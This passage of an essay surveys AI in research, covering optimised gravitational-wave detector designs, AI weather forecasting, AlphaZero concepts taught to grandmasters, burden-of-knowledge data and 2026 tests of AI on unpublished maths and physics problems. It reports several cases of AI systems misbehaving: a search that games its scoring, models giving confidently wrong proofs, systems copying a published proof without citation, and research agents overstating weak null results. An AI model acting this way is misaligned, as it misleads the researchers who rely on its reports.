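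The experiment worked four years later. Robert Fickler, who helped to carry it out, thought the group could have come up with the design too, "but we didn't". So this design, like the ideas that Artiles and colleagues' system looks for, was one that physicists could follow once they saw it. Another of Melvin's designs contained a trick that Krenn and his colleagues didn't recognize at first. After working it out, they published it in 2017 as a general method that physicists could use without the program.

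Krenn later turned to gravitational waves. The LIGO observatory in the United States detects them by splitting a laser beam between two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave stretches one arm and shortens the other, which changes how the two beams combine when they return.

In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) looked for better detector layouts. Ten mirrors and beam splitters can form more than 100 million layouts, each with its own distances and reflectivities to adjust. The physicists described a single large grid of optical parts, with up to 463 adjustable numbers, instead of trying layouts one at a time. Making a mirror fully transparent is the same as removing it, so a program can move between layouts by changing the numbers gradually.

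Their program, Urania, ran a thousand of these searches in parallel. It returned most often to the best designs found so far, adjusted them slightly and removed parts that made no difference. Together, the searches took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or about 170 years on a single processor.

Urania could also exploit weaknesses in the scoring, a problem that Tomašev and colleagues describe in simulations. Krenn and colleagues scored each design at 100 frequencies. When they used fewer, the program found designs that were very sensitive at the tested frequencies but of little use between them. An unexplained design can therefore be a new idea or one that only does well on the test, and explaining it is one way to find out which.

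Krenn and colleagues compared Urania's designs with Voyager, a planned upgrade to LIGO. For each scientific goal, they first optimized more than 50 of Voyager's settings, so that Urania's designs could outperform it only by having a better layout. They write that 50 designs outperformed Voyager in simulation, but their breakdown adds up to 59: 39 for the aftermath of neutron star collisions, 10 for the earliest black holes, 7 for general use and 3 for supernovae.

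The best design for neutron stars was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimized Voyager. At that sensitivity, a detector could pick up events 4.1 times as far away, so it would cover about 69 times the volume of space and should detect about 69 times as many events. The team's project page, Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, gives the increase as about 50 times. Nobody has built any of the designs, and the page lists several sources of noise that the simulations leave out, such as the constant small corrections that keep the mirrors aligned. Some parts would also have to match their specified reflectivity to about 0.1%.

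Krenn and Champion recall that half a year of study did not reveal why the designs worked. The team eventually explained three of them after simplifying each by hand. Most of the designs they examined feed two lasers into the arms separately instead of splitting one laser between them. The general-purpose design needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses one 152-watt laser.

In the supernova design, the light pushes on mirrors that weigh only 10 grams. The mirrors move slightly, which changes the path of the light and makes the signal about a thousand times stronger while adding little noise. Krenn and colleagues tested this explanation by simulating mirrors of infinite mass, which light can't move, and the extra signal disappeared. Physicists already knew the effect from LIGO's layout, and the new design extends it to a different layout.

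The team could explain the neutron-star design only by simplifying it to a version with half the sensitivity. If that loss applies equally at all the relevant frequencies, the simplified detector would detect about nine times as many events as Voyager, compared with 69 times as many for the original design.

The team put all the designs in a public collection, the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo, hoping that other physicists would learn from them. Many of the tricks were still baffling when the journal version of the paper came out in April 2025, according to Hanks, editor of the online magazine The Debrief. He quoted Krenn as saying that "the task of humans is to understand what the machine has done".

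The work of explaining these designs may grow faster than people can keep up with. Krenn and a colleague (2025) presented a simulator that speeds up the search by not repeating the calculation many times for each adjustment. Klimesch's *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* describes a newer search whose biases differ from those of human experts. Faster searches will produce more designs, and people still simplify and explain each one by hand.

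In this case, the missing explanations reflect the present state of research. Urania is an ordinary numerical search, with no large neural network to decipher, and physicists know every law that the designs depend on. They can calculate the light at any point in a detector. For most of the designs, they still lack a short account of which parts matter and why, but the three successes suggest that more work would explain some of the others.

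### Weather forecasts

Weather centres have traditionally calculated forecasts from physical laws. They divide the atmosphere into a grid, and a supercomputer applies the equations for how air, heat and moisture move to each cell, advancing the forecast a few minutes at a time. An AI model instead learns from about 40 years of past weather. It predicts the state of the atmosphere several hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one.

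AI weather forecasts are often better than physics-based ones. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts is widely considered the best forecaster in the world. Google DeepMind's GenCast, described in *Nature* in December 2024, beat the centre's physics-based system on 97% of 1,320 measures. The centre began running its own AI model alongside the physics-based one in February 2025 and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures. The American weather service followed in December 2025 with its first AI model, which predicted the paths of hurricanes better than its conventional model but their strength less well.

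AI weather models do less well on extremes. Ana Bastos, an Earth-system scientist at Leipzig University, told Quanta Magazine that even great AI models tend to underestimate the most extreme events, and that they may perform poorly as the climate moves away from the conditions in their training data. A colleague of hers had predicted that climate scientists would soon be able to "throw physics in the trash bin". In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested several leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The European centre's physics-based model did better on all three, and the AI models' underestimates were largest for events that broke the old record by a wide margin.

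Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam (2024) also tested directly whether such models have learned physics, by giving Huawei's Pangu-Weather artificial situations that never occur in weather records. They added a steady source of heat over the tropics in one test and placed a small, weak vortex over the Atlantic in another. Waves spread out from the heat and the vortex grew into a hurricane, much as theory predicts.

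The same model failed to reproduce the butterfly effect. When Tobias Selz and George Craig (2023) made tiny changes to its starting conditions, the resulting differences grew far too slowly. In the real atmosphere they grow very quickly at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast.

Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) removed all the strong tropical cyclones from the training data of another model, FourCastNet, and tested it on the strongest kind. It predicted storms that were much too weak. When they removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean, its forecasts there were better, because it could apply what it had learned from storms elsewhere. But it couldn't extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones, which a model that had learned the general laws should have been able to do.

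Scientists mostly lack an explanation of how the AI model produces its forecast, rather than of the weather itself. Meteorologists know the laws that govern moving air and can usually use them to explain a storm. People can't follow every step of a physics-based forecast either, but a forecaster can say what each equation represents.

Part of the gap may still be about the weather. Physics-based models can't calculate individual small clouds, so they approximate them. If an AI model beats physics-based models partly because it has found a better approximation, it contains information about clouds that meteorologists would like to have but can't yet extract.

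### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

The best evidence that people can recover such knowledge comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became much stronger than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that many human chess concepts had nevertheless emerged inside it (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that humans didn't have and tried to teach them to some of the best players in the world (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

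They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal numbers. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and picks the most promising. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it chose with one it rejected and looked for a list of weights, v, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of internal numbers after t moves of the chosen continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the same for the rejected one. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Many lists of weights satisfy this condition, so they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size. That list usually has few nonzero entries, which keeps out irrelevant information.

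Most of the candidate concepts were useless, so the researchers filtered them in two steps. First, they used example positions to teach each concept to an early version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned it, and kept the concept only if that version improved on new examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would have passed both filters.

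Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts without being told what the concepts were. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
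| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In a puzzle illustrating one of the concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn before moving it to the same square. The detour leaves Black's king slightly exposed, though it seems to waste time. Several moves later, White can therefore give up the queen for two weaker pieces and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

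Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 (a measure of how much such an average would vary by chance), but their counts imply at least 0.3. The gain is still probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than they suggest.

The improvement may also have causes other than learning the concepts. The second set of puzzles could have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. The grandmasters might only have learned to expect strange moves, a possibility that Schut and colleagues raise. When they taught the early version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games to check for general learning, and it learned much less from those. They ran no such comparison with the grandmasters,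 so the study, which they call a proof of concept, doesn't show whether the grandmasters learned new concepts or got a better feel for AlphaZero's style.

If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they understood them only partly. They could predict some new cases, but nobody put the concepts fully into words. Schut and colleagues print two example puzzles for one concept and admit that it isn't obvious what the two have in common. The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "not natural", and found the positions "very complicated".

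Chess is an easier case than biology or weather because its rules are simple and known, so only the model's play needs explaining. Schut and colleagues could treat AlphaZero's move as the right answer, whereas a biologist would have to test a protein model's idea in a laboratory. The researchers also selected concepts that another program could learn from examples, so their results can't show how much of AlphaZero's remaining knowledge people could never learn.

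## Publication and productivity data on the growing burden of knowledge

A new researcher may need a decade to learn a field before contributing to it. Economists and sociologists have tried to measure how much this burden has grown, using patents, research budgets and citations.

### Inventors who start later and know a smaller part

Benjamin Jones, who also built the bottleneck model, named the problem in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008). Everyone is born knowing nothing, so as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. People can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or they can learn a smaller part of the field and rely on colleagues for the rest. For example, Ted Hoff had the first idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design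 into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who was perhaps the only person in the world who knew how.

In Jones's model, a team must collectively know everything an invention requires. Suppose each person knows half of it, so two people are enough. If the required knowledge then doubles and the next generation learns only 50% more, the share each person knows falls from half to three-eighths, and the team needs a third member.

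Jones looked for this pattern in 2.1 million U.S. patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose 35%, from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technological fields. Inventors working alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. Among people who obtained their first patent between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at that patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.

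The age figure is the weakest of the three. Patents don't record birth dates, so Jones took them from a public website, which he could do only for inventors whose patents listed a postcode. Most of these inventors had not signed their rights over to an employer. He acknowledges they are not a random sample, although the trend remained when he adjusted for the differences he could measure.

Fields with more to learn had larger teams, but their inventors didn't start later. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average and patents for amusement devices had 1.41, yet people in almost every field made their first invention at about 29. Jones argues that fewer people would enter a field that demanded many more years of study for the same income, so those who do enter specialize instead of studying longer.

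Longer education could result, for example, from employers demanding more degrees, and larger teams from cheaper communication. Jones argues that the combination is harder to explain in such ways. People who study for longer should gain broader knowledge, so if their expertise is narrower instead, there is probably more to learn before reaching the research frontier.

He also writes that the burden could fall if a scientific revolution replaced many separate facts with a simpler theory, or if better teaching let people learn faster. The Teacher AI that Krenn and Champion want would, if built, help with the teaching.

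### More researchers for the same progress

If each researcher has more to learn, the same number of researchers should achieve less. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether they do. (This Jones is Charles, whose work on AI and growth came up earlier.) They measured

research productivity = growth rate ÷ number of researchers

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The growth rate stayed roughly constant from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers to maintain it. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the resulting fall in productivity per researcher at about 6.8% a year, which halves it roughly every ten years.

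For the 18-fold increase, Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so more expensive laboratories also count as more researchers. They found that research productivity for the United States as a whole halves every 13 years (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2018). To keep income per person growing at a constant rate, the country would have to double its research effort every 13 years.

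Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that constant percentage growth is an odd standard, because each doubling is a much larger step than the one before. After 21 doublings, the next one adds about two million times as many transistors to a chip as the first did. If that takes 18 times as many researchers, each adds over 100,000 times as many transistors as a researcher did in the early 1970s. Whether productivity has fallen therefore depends on which output matters, transistors or percentage growth. Economists usually care about percentages, because those determine how fast living standards rise.

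We also can't tell from these figures why progress takes more effort. Very small transistors may be hard to make however much an engineer knows. *Against the burden of knowledge*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that ideas may face growing barriers to becoming products, or that scientific institutions waste the extra money. In Benjamin Jones's model, a growing burden of knowledge and a shortage of easy ideas slow growth in the same way, so we can't distinguish them using growth data. A superintelligence that mastered every field would escape the burden of knowledge, but not a shortage of easy ideas.

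### Whether papers have become less disruptive

Researchers who know only a small area might be more likely to extend earlier work than to overturn it. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, reported a steep decline in work that overturns what came before. Their main data were 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. They scored each one by what later authors cited over the next five years:

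disruption index = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its sources, and R is the number that cite only its sources. If six of ten later papers cite only the paper, two cite both, and two cite only the sources, the index is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4.

The scale runs from −1 to 1. A high score means later researchers no longer needed the older work. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it replaced earlier models such as Linus Pauling's triple helix. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which used existing theorems to develop a method for calculating the structure of electrons, scores −0.22. Both papers contributed to Nobel prizes, so a low score doesn't mean a paper is unimportant.

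Park and colleagues found that the average disruptiveness score of papers fell between 1945 and 2010, from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Patents also became less disruptive, although the article gives inconsistent ranges for the decline, 79–92% in the text and 94–96% in a caption. The yearly number of highly disruptive papers hardly changed, so they became a smaller share of a growing total. Park and colleagues linked the decline to researchers drawing on a narrower range of earlier work, as would be expected if the burden of knowledge were growing.

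Missing data could produce the same decline. Suppose a database lost the example paper's reference list. The two papers that cite both it and its sources would seem to cite only it, and the two that cite only its sources would drop out of the calculation. The index would rise from 0.4 to 8 ÷ 8 = 1, the highest possible score. If old records lack references more often than new ones, the average index will fall over time even if science hasn't changed.

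Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that the reported decline came largely from errors in the data. A fault in plotting software had omitted 972,161 papers, all with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1, from the charts in the 2023 article, although the averages included them. When they removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. In a similar database, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. They checked the originals of 100 such papers and found references in 93. They also shuffled the citations at random and found almost the same decline.

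*Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that *Nature* published the criticism on 12 August 2026. By then the criticism had a milder title, which included the claim that such errors "can partially drive" the decline. Park, Leahey and Funk, who wrote the original article, replied in the same volume. In a preprint of the reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), they accused their critics of using worse data. They wrote that about a fifth of the critics' sample wasn't research. It included millions of editorials and obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*, none of which would be expected to cite anything. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked by hand, 48 were also in the database used for the 2023 article. The database had recorded the references of 45 correctly, and the original study had excluded the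 other three.

Park and colleagues then left out every paper without references and still found a decline. The average paper from 2010 ranked 15.5 percentile points lower than the average paper from 1945, a slightly larger change than the rise in women's share of research teams over the same period. When they applied the critics' statistical adjustment to the original data, the index fell by 0.082. They compare this drop with the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

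The two universities announced opposite results. Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *VUB research reshapes the global debate on scientific innovation* reports that almost the entire decline disappears, while INSEAD, Park's business school, quotes the reply's finding that "the decline is still there and it is large". Both descriptions have some basis. The adjusted fall of 0.082 is only about a fifth of the falls of 0.36 and 0.48 in the original article, but the adjustment accounts for changes in citation habits as well as missing references. Disruptiveness has probably declined, but by much less than the 2023 headlines suggested.

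Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) list 105 studies of whether innovation is becoming less disruptive. Most report a decline, including some that use text or the turnover of leading firms instead of citations. The 2023 article was written by some of the same people, so the list isn't fully independent evidence. The evidence for a decline is weaker for patents. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) attributes the apparent decline to gaps in the patent data and, after correcting for them, finds disruption rising in several areas of computing and communications, according to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024).

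The second of these papers also raises a problem that would remain even if the records were perfect. Modern papers have longer reference lists, so later papers that cite a new paper are more likely to cite one of its sources too, which lowers its score. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) argues in reply that the length of the list makes no difference after controlling for how often later papers cite its most popular source. On this account, the index mainly measures whether a paper replaces its most-cited source. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) casts doubt on whether citation counts can identify a change of paradigm at all, since nobody has explained why authors' citing habits should reflect one. Citation counts are an even poorer guide to understanding, because a paper would score high whether it replaced a confusing theory with a clear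 one or a clear theory with a machine's unexplained predictions.

### More papers on a narrower range of topics

AI could lighten the burden of knowledge by supplying expertise that researchers lack, or add to it by helping them write more papers. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, based on their titles and abstracts, and it found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.

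Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Those who went on to lead a research project did so 1.37 years sooner. Some of the advantage may come from who adopts AI, since an ambitious scientist in a well-funded laboratory would probably publish more anyway. The gap remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

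They measured the range of topics by using another model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects had similar lists. They then drew samples of papers and measured how spread out each sample was. Samples of AI papers were 4.63% less spread out than samples of other papers. Researchers seem to have used AI mostly where data were plentiful, which would leave out questions such as how natural phenomena began. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, so the work that followed was less connected.

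The abstract describes the 4.63% as a shrinkage in the topics that scientists study collectively, but the measurement compares AI papers with other papers. AI papers make up 0.75% of the total, so they could not have narrowed science as a whole by nearly that much. If most scientists adopted AI in the same way, the narrowing could become serious. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited, with large differences between ways of using it. The two findings are compatible, because papers can each combine ideas in a new way and still address the same few problems.

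Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers had smaller teams, averaging 5.57 members instead of 6.90. Junior scientists accounted for two-thirds of the difference, with 1.99 per team instead of 2.89. This reverses the trend that Jones found in patents, as one would expect if AI did work that had needed an extra specialist or assistant. But the teams may have differed for other reasons, such as AI projects needing less laboratory work. Most of the data come from before language models were common, and the study leaves out computer science and mathematics, where AI systems have since made the most progress.

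### Too many papers for one reader

Geology is the smallest of the six sciences in Hao and colleagues' data, but it is still too large for one person to follow. The data contain about 2.4 million geology papers, an average of roughly 53,000 a year. A geologist who read ten papers every working day would finish 2,500 in a year, less than 5% of that average, and output is now well above the average. A biologist reading at the same rate would cover about 0.6% of the average yearly output in biology.

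The load is growing fastest in AI research. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its organizers. AAAI, another large conference, reviewed 23,680 papers for its main programme in January 2026, 83% more than a year earlier, and accepted 4,167. Its organizers nearly tripled the number of reviewers, to more than 28,000. They also gave each paper an AI-written review, which had no score and did not replace any human reviewer.

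So the number of reviewers can keep up, at least for a while, but a conference can't triple the number of experts in a year. NeurIPS has tested whether its decisions became less reliable as it grew by sending some papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees reached different decisions on 26% of these papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021, although the conference had grown more than fivefold in between. The decisions were already fairly arbitrary in 2014, and growth didn't make them noticeably worse. The second test came before language models made it easy to write both papers and reviews.

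Releases such as OpenAI's 722 manuscripts increase the amount of work to review without adding reviewers. Counts of papers and submissions show that no one can keep up with a whole field, but they don't show whether any single result is beyond human understanding.

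## Tests of AI systems on research problems

AI would relieve researchers of some of this load if it could do research without them. Companies rarely announce their failures, so it is better to test this by choosing the problems, the budget or the judges before any AI system starts, and then counting every attempt. Several groups ran such tests in 2026.

### First Proof

First Proof, the project that Terence Tao singled out, uses unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research, where they often have to prove smaller statements on the way to a larger result. In the informal first round, in February 2026, the organizers posted ten problems and kept the solutions encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the problems with AI. Participants ran their own systems, and nobody verified how much help those systems had from people. The organizers also tried public models, including GPT-5.2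 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. These produced confident proofs of all ten statements, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI used an unreleased model and claimed five correct proofs, then six, though mathematicians soon pointed out possible gaps in at least one. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems people had picked the best of a few attempts, so its claim doesn't show how often the model would succeed alone.

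The second round, in June, was much stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran all four systems themselves (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Each system received the ten problems at once and had 24 hours to solve them without human help. While choosing the problems, the contributors had tried them on several leading models for up to 30 minutes each. Those models solved none of the final ten, so the set was probably harder for AI than a random sample of unpublished results.

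Thirty specialists refereed the answers without knowing which system had written each one. Two or three of them read each answer and rated it as they would a journal submission: essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. An error was minor if the referee would trust another expert to fix it without checking the correction.

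Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. The time people had spent on a problem did not reliably predict whether AI could solve it. Three mathematicians had spent four to five weeks on whether a certain equation with random noise can settle into more than one long-run pattern. One AI system solved it with a different approach that impressed the referees. But no system made much progress on a problem about mapping one four-dimensional box onto another, which Larry Guth of MIT had solved in about two weeks of part-time work.

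The systems did best on problems that resembled published results. Three of them solved a problem related to Richard Schwartz's theorem about how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band. All three adapted his published proof, and two reused even his labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism. Many answers also explained routine steps in great detail but said little about the hardest ones, which makes a proof slow to check.

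In October, thirty referees graded five systems on ten new problems. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, an academic program that calls several companies' models many times and checks their work, solved nine of the ten. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself. In June, ProofCouncil had solved seven, and OpenAI's entry, the older ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, had solved five.

| | February | June | October |
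|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organizers | Organizers |
| Human help | Nobody verified | None | None |
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Correct, best public system | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Correct, OpenAI's entry | 6 of 10 claimed | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The problems were different each time, and with only ten of them, a difference of one or two could be luck. The software around a model also matters. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean, another academic program, solved only four problems, even though First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra among MerLean's models. ProofCouncil did better with Astra, but its run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra alone.

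The October scoring deducted marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to decline problems they can't solve. Declining saves mathematicians the time they would have spent finding the mistake in a wrong answer. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and solved three of the other five. Humanize, the only entry built on a model that anyone can download, solved none of the problems.

Some of the problems also state part of the answer. A system asked to prove that a certain number is √3 doesn't have to discover the number or decide that it is worth knowing. Abouzaid and colleagues write that coming up with good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving things, but that they have no concrete proposal for testing that ability.

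### Calculations in physics

Physicists have built a similar test in which software grades the answers. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physics, each with a numerical answer that is hard to guess. An agent is an AI model with tools that let it run programs and, in this case, search the literature. A leading specialist could solve a typical problem within a day, but no physicist would have the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50.

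GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 unpublished physics problems, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Without the web it still solved 92%. In preliminary results from September, the best models had solved about 60%, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026). Astra's score was at first close to 90%. To learn where it had gone wrong, the researchers asked it to compare its answers with the human ones, and it found subtle errors in the human ones. If the researchers rechecked only the answers they had marked wrong, the review could raise the score but not lower it. Andreas Karch, the physicist who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it finds something to criticize in almost all of them.

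Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because solving them means applying known techniques to a slightly new case. Before physicists have such a problem to solve, they must build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into a calculation. AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, and the researchers think people are still needed for these earlier stages.

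### Open problems on a fixed budget

Both of those tests use solved problems, but the research organization Epoch AI built one from unsolved problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and 652 of those in Thomas Bloom's online catalogue were still unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that gives each model one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The model must write a proof or disproof in Lean that passes an automatic checker. Epoch AI tested five models, and only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It solved two, or 3%.

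Epoch AI also made many less systematic attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different software. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 problems. The solutions to the three extra problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, more than the official budget allowed. On two of them, the model succeeded in only one of three tries.

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The successful attempts account for less than $6,000 of the overall total. With the failures included, each of the five solutions cost about $44,000, though the successes alone could suggest that solving an important open problem costs only a few hundred dollars.

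A model may also find a proof and then fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof relied on. The 3% may therefore underestimate how often the model finds the right idea.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of manuscripts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the release covers 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave its model, or about 9%. OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372, which would be about 6% of the original list. It withdrew three proofs within days of the release.

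Other tests on open problems have given similarly low scores. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. GPT-6 Astra scored 14% on the 82 open problems in mathematics and physics in *OpenProblemBench* (2026). Four AI models judged the answers without correct solutions to compare them against, so that score is less reliable than one based on proofs checked in Lean.

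These low scores mean that AI couldn't yet settle an open problem on demand. A mathematician who gave GPT-6 Astra one of Bloom's 68 problems and $300 would probably have gotten nothing back. The scores don't mean that people are better at the same problems, since people hadn't solved them either.

### Research without a fixed answer

Much research has no single right answer to prove or calculate. To test AI on such work, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, the AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for using the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference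 submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper got 3 out of 4 for originality. The agents proposed approaches close to the authors' own, then tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they put together by hand or generated artificially. They rejected the hypotheses and presented this as a substantial finding. A test on a small dataset can easily miss a real effect, so the conclusions didn't follow.

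The agents also managed their time and money badly. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Over dozens of rounds of review, AI reviewers told them that the papers were not good enough and raised many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents mainly added caveats instead of redesigning the studies.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own methods. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. But both models are older than the ones that did best in the October tests of mathematics and physics, so current models might do better.

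Automated researchers were more successful when they had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, such as deceiving or flattering users. Public tests already measured each kind. The agents looked for training methods and data that would improve a model's scores without greatly reducing its general ability. Their best methods also worked on a test that the researchers had held back, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so the agents had not simply tuned the model to the tests they could see.

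The researchers also asked 28 experienced people to devise methods for the same tests, and the agents' best methods worked better. But the people had at most eight hours and had to produce a method in one go, while the agents could develop a starting idea further, and the comparison uses only the best of what they found. A person who could test and revise a method for as long as the agents did might have closed some of the gap. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results, which suggests that they needed little guidance once someone had chosen the problem and the measure of success.

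### Ideas that look better on paper

In principle, AI could contribute ideas for people to carry out. Earlier studies had found that reviewers rated AI's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether such ideas lead to better research. They randomly assigned 43 expert researchers to carry out ideas written by either experts or a language model, and reviewers scored the results.

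The scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the changes:

| Measure | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone had tried the ideas, expert reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective than the human ones, scoring them 6.00 on average compared with 4.83. Afterwards, the human ideas scored slightly higher (4.78 to 4.13), but that difference could be chance. There is stronger evidence that the reviewers overrated the AI ideas before seeing the results.

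The ideas in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* came from models that are now well out of date, so the gap may be smaller or absent with current models. The study needs repeating, but most newer work addresses other questions. For example, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the range of AI ideas with the range in published papers, which doesn't show how well the ideas would turn out.

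### Why AI does better on work that software can check

AI did well in several of the tests where software could check the work, and badly in the one where an agent had to decide what a good answer would look like:

| Task | Who or what checked the work | Best result |
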